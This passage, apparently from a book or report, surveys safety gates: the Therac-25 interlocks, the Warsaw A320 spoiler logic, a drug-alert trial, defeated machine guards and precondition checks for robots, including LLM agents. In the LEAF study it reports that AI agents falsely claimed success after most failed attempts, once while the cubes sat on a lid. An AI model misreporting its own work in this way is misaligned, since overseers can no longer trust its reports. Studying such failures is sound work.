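The second factor is the false-permit rate, *m*, for this kind of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 treatments and that a separate interlock would miss one such error in 1,000. Patients would then receive an overdose once in ten million treatments. But an interlock in the same software as the controller can share its faults. If the bug that causes the controller's error also disables the interlock, *m* is 1 and the overdose rate remains one in 10,000.

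The Therac-25's routines communicated through shared memory without proper synchronisation, so one could act on a value that another was about to change. The setup routine that was waiting for permission to proceed also used Class3 to control whether the turntable check would run.

AECL's calculations may have assumed that the machine's safeguards were more independent than they were. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty turntable switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It improved the switches and told hospitals that safety had increased by "at least five orders of magnitude". Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have combined the probability of a switch failure with the chance that other interlocks would fail too. The calculation did not include software errors. The machine at Yakima received the improvements in September 1985 and injured its first patient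 in December. The hospital's physicist later cited AECL's figure as a reason the staff had not suspected an overdose.

In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended a better remedy, a device called a potentiometer that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. The Canadian regulator and the clinic's lawyer also asked for an independent check. AECL did not announce one until February 1987, after the sixth accident. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called for a hardware interlock on the turntable and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment.

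The final plan, in July 1987, combined checks before firing with a faster response afterwards. The beam could not start with the turntable in the mirror position or between positions, and a new hardware circuit would shut it off after a single excessive pulse. Previously, the machine had needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The new circuit was independent of the software but still relied on signals from the ion chambers. The potentiometer gave separate evidence of the turntable's position.

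AECL added the hardware gate after the accidents, so we can't tell from them how many overdoses it would have prevented. The wrong beam settings came from software errors, not from the lack of a gate. Leveson and Turner also blame poor follow-up of accident reports, weak software engineering and unrealistic risk estimates, and they warn against naming a single cause. Three of the six accidents have no established software fault. The comparison with the Therac-20 is also imperfect, because the two machines differed in other ways and nobody recorded how often the Therac-20's circuits had stopped a dangerous beam.

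The Therac-25 accidents were also unusual among software accidents because the faults were coding errors. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson (2017) argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers specified but they specified the wrong thing. A separate gate can catch a controller that breaks the rules, but if engineers build both from the same incomplete list of conditions, the gate will permit the same unsafe actions.

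## Safety checks that blocked the right action

At Fort Totten and in the Therac-25 treatment rooms, people died because a gate allowed an action it should have stopped. A gate can also do serious harm by wrongly blocking a protective action, such as braking an aircraft or treating an infection. Even minor false blocks can lead to injuries if they happen so often that people disable the gate.

### Lufthansa Flight 2904

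On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (about 130 km/h) and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The impact killed a captain who was checking the other pilot's flying, and a passenger died of carbon monoxide poisoning in the burning cabin.

An airliner has three main ways of slowing down on a runway. Spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise to reduce lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. On this A320, each system had its own safety check, which had to be passed before the system would work. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the conditions below. The main landing gear has a leg under each wing,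 with a shock absorber that compresses under load.

| System | Condition, once the pilots had selected it |
|---|---|
| Spoilers | Both shock absorbers compressed, with at least 6,300 kg on each, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both legs turning faster than 80% of a computed reference speed |

The pilots could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers. Airbus had good reason to be strict, because these devices can destroy an aircraft if they deploy in flight. In May 1991, a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok. The aircraft broke up, and all 223 people on board died. Spoilers are dangerous even just above the runway. Airbus describes a landing in which the aircraft bounced, the pilot pushed the nose down and pulled the thrust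 levers to idle, and the spoilers extended. The aircraft hit the runway so hard that its nose wheels broke off and one went into an engine.

The Warsaw crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew faster than normal as a precaution. Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots of extra speed, but they were flying about 29 knots above the normal 130 when they passed 50 feet. The tower had reported a wind from ahead and to the right. By the time they landed, it had shifted to give them an 18-knot tailwind, above the aircraft's limit of 10. The pilot banked right to counter the crosswind, so the right landing gear touched down first.

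| Time | Event | Distance along the 2,800 m runway |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main wheels touch down | 770 m |
| 15:33:51 | Nose wheels touch down | 1,028 m |
| 15:33:52 | Pilots select full reverse thrust | 1,113 m |
| 15:33:57 | Left main wheels touch down | 1,525 m |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m |
| 15:34:02 | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m |
| 15:34:19 | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m |

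The gate detected the landing nine seconds after the first touchdown, by which time the aircraft had travelled 755 metres along the runway. The wheel brakes engaged about four seconds later.

Even with the wings level, the spoilers would have been about four seconds late. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that when the nose wheels touched down, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both shock absorbers took 12.6. The alternative condition, wheel speed, was not met either. Worn tyres were sliding on a layer of water, so the wheels in contact with the runway did not spin up properly.

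The safety check on the spoilers was partly circular. Extending the spoilers would have put weight on the wheels, but they could extend only once the wheels were carrying weight or spinning.

The Polish commission blamed the accident on the crew's decisions, because the crew could still have abandoned the landing. It listed the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. Leyman's model supports blaming both. He calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop. It would have needed 2,745 metres without the delay in braking, or 2,700 metres if the extra speed had been kept to 20 knots. Either change alone would have kept it on the runway, but by less than 110 metres, and Leyman had to estimate some of the aerodynamic figures from experience.

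Regulators later required a better condition. In August 1996, GSAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), a French airworthiness directive, required A320 and A321 spoilers to extend partially when only one main leg has compressed. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, proposed the same requirement in December 1997 because of possible braking delays in strong crosswinds and on contaminated runways, and issued a final rule in February 1998. One compressed leg is weaker evidence of a landing than two, so the spoilers extend only partially. At Warsaw, the right leg compressed enough at first contact to trip its switch, so the new rule would probably have raised some of the spoilers much earlier and helped the left leg to settle.

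The change did not remove every false block. In *Airbus A318/A319/A320/A321 Standard Operating Procedures* (2008), the European regulator EASA warned that spoilers had failed to deploy in several overruns because one thrust lever was above idle. The condition is sensible because a lever above idle can mean that the pilots intend to take off again, but in these overruns the lever was simply in the wrong position. Automatic braking depended on the spoilers deploying, so the false block disabled it too.

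Accident investigations can show how a safety check wrongly blocked an action and what might have prevented the error, but not how many disasters the same check has averted, because nobody investigates a flight on which the spoilers correctly stayed down. The Warsaw crash is therefore evidence against the particular conditions used on that A320, not against having a safety check.

### A drug alert that delayed treatment

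In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a randomised trial in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* that compared a strict safety check with a lenient one. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Hospital prescribing software normally warns about the combination, but it produces so many warnings that doctors tend to ignore them.

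In hospitals, a soft stop is a warning that the doctor can simply acknowledge, and a hard stop is one that prevents the order. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* notes that some hard stops allow the order after a substantial extra step, such as consulting a pharmacist. Strom's team used what they called a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, it blocked the order unless the doctor certified that the patient needed both drugs, and the researchers deliberately made certifying this inconvenient.

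The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to this alert or to the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. The trial began in August 2006. The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other and triggered 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the odds that a clinician would reorder the drug were about an eighth as high with the near-hard-stop alert.

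The university's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after about six months, because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had needed the blocked drug immediately and received it late. For two of them the drug was the antibiotic, and for the other two it was warfarin. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four patients came to harm. The board had initially rejected the study because it thought the new alert was so obviously effective that giving the control group the usual procedure would be unethical.

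The main result therefore needs careful interpretation, because the ten-minute measure counts it as a success when a doctor gives up on an order that the patient needs. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have stopped an order, so the stricter gate stopped roughly 85 more and caused four known delays. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those 85 orders would have caused serious bleeding and how dangerous each delay was. The trial is strong evidence that the gate changed prescribing, because the researchers assigned it at random, but much weaker evidence about whether patients were better off. In terms of the cost formula, the trial measured how often the gate blocked an order but not the losses from blocking or allowing one.

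After the trial, the two hospitals relied on a call from a pharmacist when a doctor ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, and some of them, such as certain patients with HIV, needed it.

Research on prescribing alerts in general is more favourable. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) systematically reviews 69 studies of strict and lenient alerts. Almost all found better prescribing, and most of those that followed patients also found better outcomes. The reviewers identified the four delays in Strom's trial as an exception. They also noted a study in which an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment after heart surgery was followed by a rise in surgical wound infections. The review supports using alerts but can't show how strict they should be, because most of the alerts only interrupted the doctor.

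Frequent false alarms can lead doctors to dismiss correct warnings too, as happened with the Metro's staff. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90%. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) discusses a survey in which British hospital nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. The survey does not prove that the alerts were responsible, because the nurses rated themselves at a single point in time and busier wards may produce both more alerts and more overrides.

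A high override rate can reflect good judgment rather than carelessness. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it more than half the time, most commonly because they planned to repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient first. The researchers judged that the doctors had understood the advice and had good clinical reasons to wait. Doctors who accepted the alert's default order signed it only about a third of the time, so a click on "accept" is poor evidence that the patient received the treatment.

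### Bypassed machine guards

In factories, people usually respond to an obstructive safety check by disabling it. Many machines have a guard door with an interlock switch that allows the machine to run only while the door is closed. A part on the door, called an actuator, operates the switch. If a worker puts a spare actuator into the switch, the interlock wrongly allows the machine to run with the door open, and a colleague who does not know about the spare may still trust it. *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015), an information sheet from DGUV, the German accident insurers, has a photograph of a switch with a spare actuator in place.

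*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports the first large German study of this practice, carried out for HVBG, the federation of industrial accident insurers. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) summarise the results in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*. The most recent follow-up is *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), published by the insurers' association DGUV.

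| | 2006 study | Survey of 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 940, from safety experts | 839, mostly from safety professionals |
| Industry | Metalworking | All sectors |
| What respondents estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Permanently defeated | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

These totals do not show that bypassing has declined, because the surveys covered different industries and counted different things. In the later survey, 57.3% of respondents thought people were bypassing safeguards on fewer machines than ten years before, while 18.5% thought the number had grown. All the percentages are estimates from people who work in safety, not counts from inspections. The later survey also recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, which may have attracted people with an interest in the problem.

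Direct observations give better evidence of why workers defeat guards. For the 2006 study, inspectors also documented 202 cases and asked the machine operators to explain them. Some machines could not perform certain tasks unless someone defeated the guard. On others, the guard slowed the work or made it hard to see, and operators rated the danger much lower than the inspectors did. Because every case involved a guard that workers had already defeated, the cases can't show how common the practice is.

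Respondents to the later survey most often named the same tasks: troubleshooting (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). A fitter looking for a fault may need to watch a part move, but the interlock stops all movement when the door opens. Requiring a closed door suits normal production, but during a repair it would be more useful to require that the machine move only slowly and under the fitter's direct control.

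In the survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as interlocked doors. For devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when a person interrupts a beam, the figure was 14.9%. DGUV suggests that workers find light barriers and similar devices less of a hindrance, although the two types may also suit different machines and tasks.

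About half the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been bypassed, and 21.3% had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat one. Some machines arrived with spare actuators. A quarter of respondents reported at least one accident caused by bypassing in the companies they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year nationwide, some of them fatal.

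In companies where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The German edition, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, adds that 36.8% of the tolerant companies had had an accident from bypassing, against 17.9% of the others. DGUV treats this as evidence of managers' influence, which is plausible, but the survey can't separate that influence from other causes. Small firms had more tolerant managers and more machines with defeated safeguards than large ones, and they paid less attention to bypassing when buying equipment. Badly designed machines also give managers more occasions to tolerate bypassing.

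### Better conditions, overrides and redesign

Designers can reduce false blocks by improving the conditions a check tests, by letting a person override it, or by changing the work so that people have less reason to get around it.

New information can reduce false blocks without adding false permits. An allergy alert, for example, could take into account that the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes two hospital alerts with design faults. One reminded doctors to verify a patient's medicines, but it appeared before the pharmacists had done their part. The other, for nurses, screened for suicide risk using old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason for the current admission. Correcting faults like these also reduces false blocks without making the gate less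 safe, but they are hard to find because a condition may work for years before an unusual landing or patient exposes the fault.

An override helps most when the person has information that the gate lacks and enough time to use it. A doctor may know that a patient needs both drugs despite the risk. The Therac-25 operators had no such information when they pressed P. The Warsaw pilots were in between. They knew that the aircraft had touched the runway, but they mistakenly believed that both main legs were down, and they would have had to recognise the problem within seconds. The Polish commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers, but one that also worked in flight would have brought back the danger the gate was meant to prevent.

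The effort needed to override a check matters too. A single key, as on the Therac-25, is easy to press by habit. Strom's alert was deliberately inconvenient to override, and some patients waited days for a drug they needed. Requiring a call to a pharmacist is a reasonable compromise where one is always available, because a second person can then judge the particular case. Other proposals include reserving strict alerts for the most serious risks, requiring a written reason for an override, and using software that learns which alerts each doctor ignores and suppresses them. The 2026 review of alerts and nursing found that each was feasible, but only in single-site studies. The software is the riskiest of these proposals, since it could suppress a correct warning that a doctor had learned to dismiss.

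An override should also end with the task. The 2020–22 survey found that safeguards on one machine in ten were permanently defeated, so they gave no protection even during work they did not obstruct. A built-in mode for setting up or repairing the machine can avoid this. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, suggest control modes in which the machine runs at perhaps a quarter of its normal speed and only while the operator holds down a control. The worker can then see the moving parts without defeating the guard. Permissive working on railways relies on the same principle.

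In KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), Ralf Apfeld, who worked on the 2006 study, says manufacturers should remove the incentive to defeat a guard, make defeating it harder, and detect when someone has done it. He puts removing the incentive first. A coded actuator is harder to replace with a spare, but a fitter who can't see the fault with the door closed will still look for another way around the guard, much as users of coding agents turn off prompts that interrupt them too often.

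The survey respondents had somewhat different priorities. When asked what helps to prevent bypassing, 72.4% chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine, and 66.9% chose a clear commitment by management. Among the manufacturers' measures, harder-to-defeat guards came next at 53.5%, ahead of easier-to-use guards at 41.5%. These answers are opinions, and the survey did not measure bypassing before and after any of the changes. The 202 observed cases, in which operators explained what the guard had prevented them from doing, are stronger evidence for redesign.

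Recorded overrides can continuously show designers where a safety check is blocking the right action. If doctors keep giving the same sound reason for dismissing an alert, its designers can add that reason to the conditions the alert checks. When a fitter bypasses a machine's door switch with a spare actuator, there is no such record, and the manufacturer may never learn why the fitter needed the door open.

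## Robot skills with precondition checks

A robot that handles loose objects needs different preconditions for each action, whereas a guard on a factory machine tests one fixed condition whatever the machine is making. Roboticists therefore divide a task into skills, such as grasping a block or stacking it on another. Each skill has preconditions and expected effects, like a STRIPS operator, and a control program that moves the arm. Many newer systems use cameras to test the preconditions again just before each skill starts.

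### Stacking four blocks

*Reactive Long Horizon Task Execution via Visual Skill and Precondition Models* (Mukherjee, Paxton and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system in which neural networks made some of the precondition checks from camera data. The system's main task was to stack four coloured blocks in a given order.

1. The networks turn the camera data and the arm's joint positions into a list of facts, such as "the red block is in the gripper".
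2. A planner finds a chain of skills whose expected effects lead to the required tower.
3. Before each skill, the robot tests the preconditions against a new image. If they hold, it runs the skill until another network estimates that the skill has finished.
4. If they do not hold, the program steps back through the plan to the nearest earlier skill that can start, and continues from there.
5. If no earlier skill can start, or the robot has used up its five retries of a skill, the planner makes a new plan from the current facts.

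If the red block slips out of the gripper on its way to the green one, the robot can't stack it. Stacking requires the red block to be in the gripper, so the check fails and the program returns to the grasping skill. If the block has rolled out of the working area, no skill in the plan can start, so the robot switches to a new plan that begins with a skill that pulls the block back.

The program uses a skill's expected effects for planning but never tests them directly. It detects a failed grasp only because the next skill's preconditions do not hold. It checks after every skill whether the whole tower is finished, but it can miss a side effect that no later precondition covers.

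The researchers compared three versions, running each 250 times per task in simulation and ten times on a real arm. In the reordering task, the robot had to take a tower apart and rebuild it in a different order.

| Version | Stacking, simulated | Reordering, simulated | Stacking, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries or new plans | 91.6% | 84.0% | 1 of 10 |
| Retries only | 95.6% | 89.2% | 6 of 10 |
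| Retries and new plans | 98.0% | 96.0% | 8 of 10 |

Recovery mattered most on the real arm, where noisy camera data and delays made the movements less precise than in simulation. The rise from one success to eight is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten trials are too few to distinguish six successes from eight. The experiment did not include a robot that made no checks, so it shows only how much responding to a failed check helps.

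### Peg-in-hole

In *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models*, Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues (2025) added checks of the whole plan before the robot moves and of the effects after each skill. In their main example, a robot must insert a blue peg into a hole in a green block, with red and black objects as obstacles.

The planner works backwards from the goal, finding a skill that would achieve it, then skills that would satisfy that skill's preconditions, and so on. This produces a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions that the robot evaluates repeatedly as it works. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, checks the conditions. Its inputs include two camera views, the plan, and a map of which objects are on or inside others.

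| Time of check | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan starts | A black cube blocks the hole, and the plan has no condition against this | Add "hole not occupied" to the preconditions for placing the peg, so that the planner removes the cube first |
| Before the grasp | The gripper holds a red object that a person put there after the plan check | Put the red object down |
| After the placement | The peg is on top of the hole, not inside it | Place it again |
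| Before or during the task | An object that the robot cannot pick up blocks the hole | Propose a new "push" skill |

The plan check can supply a condition that the programmer forgot, which partly addresses the qualification problem. It could not have detected the red object in the gripper, because the gripper was empty when the check ran. It also could not have detected the misplaced peg, because that problem arose only when the robot let go.

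The team tested the system on peg insertion, sorting objects by colour and putting an object in a drawer. They used 16 recorded failure cases and ran each ten times. The plan check alone led to success in 31.25% of runs. Checks and repairs during execution led to success in 100% of runs, with or without the plan check. Adding the plan check therefore prevented no further failures, but it made the system more efficient because it kept the robot from starting tasks it would have to back out of and reduced the number of queries to the model.

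The 31.25% depends on the mix of cases the researchers chose. A perfect score on 16 cases suggests that the test was too easy to reveal the system's limits, and Ahmad and colleagues call for harder tests. They found no false alarms in 30 runs without a failure, ten for each of the three tasks, but a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% could still produce that result.

All the checks also share the same map of objects. Success fell to 95% without camera images and to 91.25% without the map, so the model relied heavily on the map. An error in the map could make the checks before and after a skill wrong in the same way.

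### Learned preconditions

A programmer can easily write a rule that checks whether the gripper is empty, but it is much harder to write one that predicts whether a grip on a door handle will hold. *Efficient Recovery Learning using Model Predictive Meta-Reasoning* (Vats, Likhachev and Kroemer, 2022) instead defines a skill's precondition as a function *ρ*(*s*), the probability that the skill will succeed from state *s*. The state includes the robot's joint angles and the positions of the door and handle. A designer can then set a minimum probability that *ρ*(*s*) must meet before the robot starts the skill.

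The robot opened a door with three skills: grasping the handle, turning it and pulling. The researchers trained a classifier for each skill's precondition, working backwards from the goal. For pulling, they ran the skill from many simulated states and trained the classifier on whether the door opened. For turning, they counted a run as a success if it ended in a state from which pulling would work. They treated grasping the same way. Training all three classifiers took only 1,223 examples.

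A learned precondition still depends on the state estimate. If the robot's estimate of the handle's position is two centimetres off, the function may give a high probability of success for the estimated state when the skill is almost certain to fail from the real one.

### Recovery skills

After its gripper slips off a half-turned handle, the robot may be in a state where none of the three skills can start. Vats and colleagues call this a failure state. They trained recovery skills, each of which moves the robot from one type of failure state to a state where at least one skill's precondition holds again.

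To find failure states, the researchers ran the normal skills 1,000 times in simulation with inaccurate handle positions, then grouped the failure states into six types. From each type, the robot could aim for any of the three preconditions or for the open door, which made 24 possible recovery skills. The training program focused on the skills most likely to improve the overall success rate.

After a failure, a robot may do better recovering to a step other than the previous one. If we ignore how much movement each recovery takes, the chance of finishing the task is the chance that the recovery works times the chance that the remaining skills then succeed. In a made-up example, returning to the start works 95% of the time and leaves a 70% chance of opening the door, or 67% overall. Regrasping the turned handle works only 80% of the time but leaves a 90% chance of opening the door, or 72%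 overall.

| Strategy in simulation | Door opened |
|---|---|
| Learned recovery skills | 92.4% |
| Return to the previous step | 75.5% |
| Return to the start | 73.6% |
| Run all three skills in sequence regardless | 71.0% |
| Retry | 66.9% |
| No recovery | 64.4% |

The robot without a recovery skill did worse than the one that ran its three skills regardless of their preconditions. It presumably checked the preconditions and gave up when none held, in which case the check stopped some attempts that would have succeeded.

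On a real arm, recovery skills raised the number of successes from 15 to 18 out of 20 on the handle used in training, and from 27 to 34 out of 40 across four new handles. On a full-sized door with a slippery handle, successes rose only from 3 to 5 out of 10. In these trials, the researchers gave the robot the handle's exact position after its first skill, so the results show how well it recovers once it knows where the handle is. A deployed robot would have to work out the position itself.

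A recovery skill is an action, so it needs its own preconditions. In *Adaptable Recovery Behaviors in Robotics*, Ahmad, Mayr and colleagues (2024) give their peg-inserting robot one skill for lifting small obstacles away and another for pushing heavy ones. Both skills have an obstruction in the hole as their precondition and a clear hole as their expected effect. The method found workable settings in every repetition of every scenario, but the researchers had anticipated all of the failures.

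### Violated assumptions

Plans also depend on assumptions about what people and objects will do. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, consider a robot that must drive from an assembly area to a loading area without being in the same region as an obstacle. The robot plans to use the aisle, assuming the obstacle will stay in the walkway.

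Before the robot leaves the assembly area, the obstacle moves into the aisle. A monitor detects that this violates the assumption and stops the driving skill. The program then widens the assumption to allow the move just observed, and looks for a new plan. If the existing skills are not enough, it searches for a new one, in this case a route through the walkway. If it can't find one, it stops and informs the user. The safety rule against sharing a region with the obstacle stays in force throughout.

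In a demonstration with a real wheeled robot, a stone appeared on the table where the robot was about to put a block. The program took 0.4 seconds to revise its assumption that the spot was clear, 16 seconds to find another place for the block and 1.1 seconds to make a new plan. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. A 16-second delay is acceptable when placing a block on a table but would be far too long if a cup were tipping over.

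### What an attempt reveals

A camera cannot measure conditions such as friction or the distribution of weight inside a closed object. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 40 simulated tasks around such hidden obstacles. They distinguish slips from traps. A robot can often fix a slip, such as a missed grasp, by repeating the action, but in a trap the usual approach will fail every time. In one task, a key turns only anticlockwise. In another, a card lying flat on a board is too thin to grip from above, so the robot has to slide it to the edge first.

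A precondition check based on the camera image would let the robot turn the key clockwise as usual, because nothing looks wrong. The robot discovers that the lock turns counterclockwise when the key stalls. The failed attempt does little harm and provides information that more images would not have provided.

The researchers tested AI agents that controlled the simulated arm through tool calls and had up to three attempts at each task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0% of first attempts and completed 86.7% of tasks within three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 47.5% and 82.5%. GPT-6 Astra repaired an error in 87% of its first-attempt successes, so much of the recovery took place within the first attempt.

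The researchers compared agents that kept a record of their failed attempts with agents that started afresh each time, to separate learning from luck. On tasks where the scene reset between attempts, GPT-6 Astra began at 45%. Three attempts raised this to 62% without the record and 86% with it. Retrying therefore accounted for 17 percentage points of the gain, and learning from failures for about 24 more.

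The agents often misdiagnosed the failure. Telling them the hidden cause raised the recovery rate from 43% to 93% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 29% to 71% for GPT-6 Astra, so both could usually make the repair once they knew what was wrong.

On two tasks where the failure was hard to see, agents also reported success after 85% of failed attempts. In one of these tasks, a transparent lid covered a box. When the arm stopped early, Claude Opus 5.5 took this to mean that the cube had reached the bottom, and it reported that the task was complete while both cubes were sitting on the lid. Instructing the model to verify every goal condition raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, while telling it the cause of the failure raised the rate to 88%. An effect check is of little use if it relies on the same images that hid the problem.

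Xie and colleagues then instructed an agent to test its physical assumptions with small, reversible movements before doing anything irreversible, to recheck completed steps, and to change its approach after a failure. With another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, these instructions raised first-attempt success from 47.5% to 52.5% and success within three attempts from 75.0% to 90.0%. A gentle push on the lid checks a precondition by touch, so it is another trial that belongs to both designs.

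The researchers chose tasks where the usual approach fails, so the results do not show how common hidden obstacles are. The simulator also reset the scene between most attempts, but in a home someone would have to put the objects back.

### Predicting failure

A robot can also watch for signs of failure while it is acting. This matters for vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into movements. They have no explicit list of preconditions, so designers have to add any permission check outside the model.

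*FPC-VLA* (2025) checks certain gripper movements before executing them. A second model takes the current image and answers a question such as whether the gripper should close next. If the answer begins with "No", the system corrects the movement before executing it. *Foresight* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts how the scene should change as the robot moves. It raises an alarm when the observations differ too much from the prediction, as they did when a robot dropped a book it was moving to a storage caddy. The right alarm threshold can depend on conditions, and *SAFECAST* (2026) examines whether training a detector on deliberately altered scenes makes it more reliable when conditions change.

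After an alarm, a robot still has to decide whether stopping to fix the problem would be better than carrying on. *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the options at regular intervals. It predicts the results of continuing, moving the camera for a better view, and planning a new grasp, then chooses the option with the most predicted progress. The researchers tested it on five simulated tasks, with 30 runs for each figure below.

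| Strategy | No disturbance | Object displaced | View blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Move the camera on a fixed schedule | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Plan a new grasp on a fixed schedule | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| Compare predictions and choose | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% |

Moving the camera helped when something blocked the view but did harm when nothing was wrong. Across the two disturbances, comparing predictions raised the success rate from 13.3% to 30.0%. A reference version tried every option from the same simulated state and kept the one that made the most progress, but it reached only 31.7%. The system was therefore choosing almost as well as it could, and fixing most of the remaining failures would take better repairs rather than better predictions. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

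The method also improved success in all four settings on a real robot, after further training on 360 real trials. Each choice took about 1.4 seconds of computation, plus the time to move the camera, which limits the method's use when objects move quickly.

### Learning from failures

A robot's failures can also be used to train the skill itself. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) let robots attempt tasks while people recorded the outcomes and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A separate network learned to estimate how far each moment was from success. The researchers used these estimates to label actions as better or worse than expected, trained the robot's model on both kinds, and then had it produce the better kind. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and on some of the hardest tasks the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a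 given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) removes the need for human corrections after the initial training. When a robot in the fleet of up to 96 fails, the system takes about three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt. It then searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and gives the actions taken in those moments more weight in training.

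The trained models succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on five real tasks, with 120 trials per task on two robots that had not supplied training data. On a multi-stage task of packaging phones, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, as failures fell from 25 to two. This is strong evidence because it comes from real robots and a fairly large number of trials. In effect, training lets a skill succeed from more states, so fewer situations need a precondition check or a recovery. But training requires many failures, and people still had to label each outcome and reset the workspace.

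### Matching the design to the failure

These experiments suggest that the choice should depend mainly on when evidence of the problem becomes available.

| Failure | When the robot can detect it | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked hole or missing part | Before the task | Check the plan |
| Person moves an object | After planning | Check before each skill and monitor during it |
| Missed grasp or slip | During or after contact | Check the effect, then retry or use a recovery skill |
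| Unexpected friction, weight or transparent obstacle | On contact | Make a small reversible test, then change the approach |
| Frequent failure of the same skill | Over many attempts | Train the skill further |

The success rates favour recovery partly because failures did little harm in nearly all of these experiments (*U* in the earlier formula was close to zero). A dropped pan of boiling water would count as one failed trial, the same as a dropped block. Where a failed attempt could injure someone, a robot still needs a check before acting to prevent the injury, even if it cannot predict whether the skill will succeed.

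Designers can often reduce *U* instead of giving up on the attempt. A robot that turns a key gently learns that the lock is stuck without breaking the key. Similarly, a train can enter a section that may be occupied if it runs at restricted speed. This does not help when the task itself is dangerous. None of these preconditions would stop a robot from carrying out a harmful command that it is very likely to complete.

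## Robots commanded in ordinary language

When people command robots in ordinary language, a gate has to judge the command as well as the movements, because the danger can depend on what the objects are, who is nearby and what the command leaves out. For example, a robot can meet the preconditions of each skill and avoid collisions while putting a phone in a bowl full of water. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports Claude Opus 5.5 making this mistake with a real arm, a dummy phone and imitation water.

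### From a command to a decision

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which uses a language model to find hazards and fixed rules to decide what to do about them. The paper follows ISO 12100, an international standard on machine safety, in distinguishing a hazard from a hazardous situation. A hot kettle is a hazard, but it creates a hazardous situation only when a person is exposed to it. SafeGate can therefore allow a robot to carry a hot kettle if the robot can keep it away from people.

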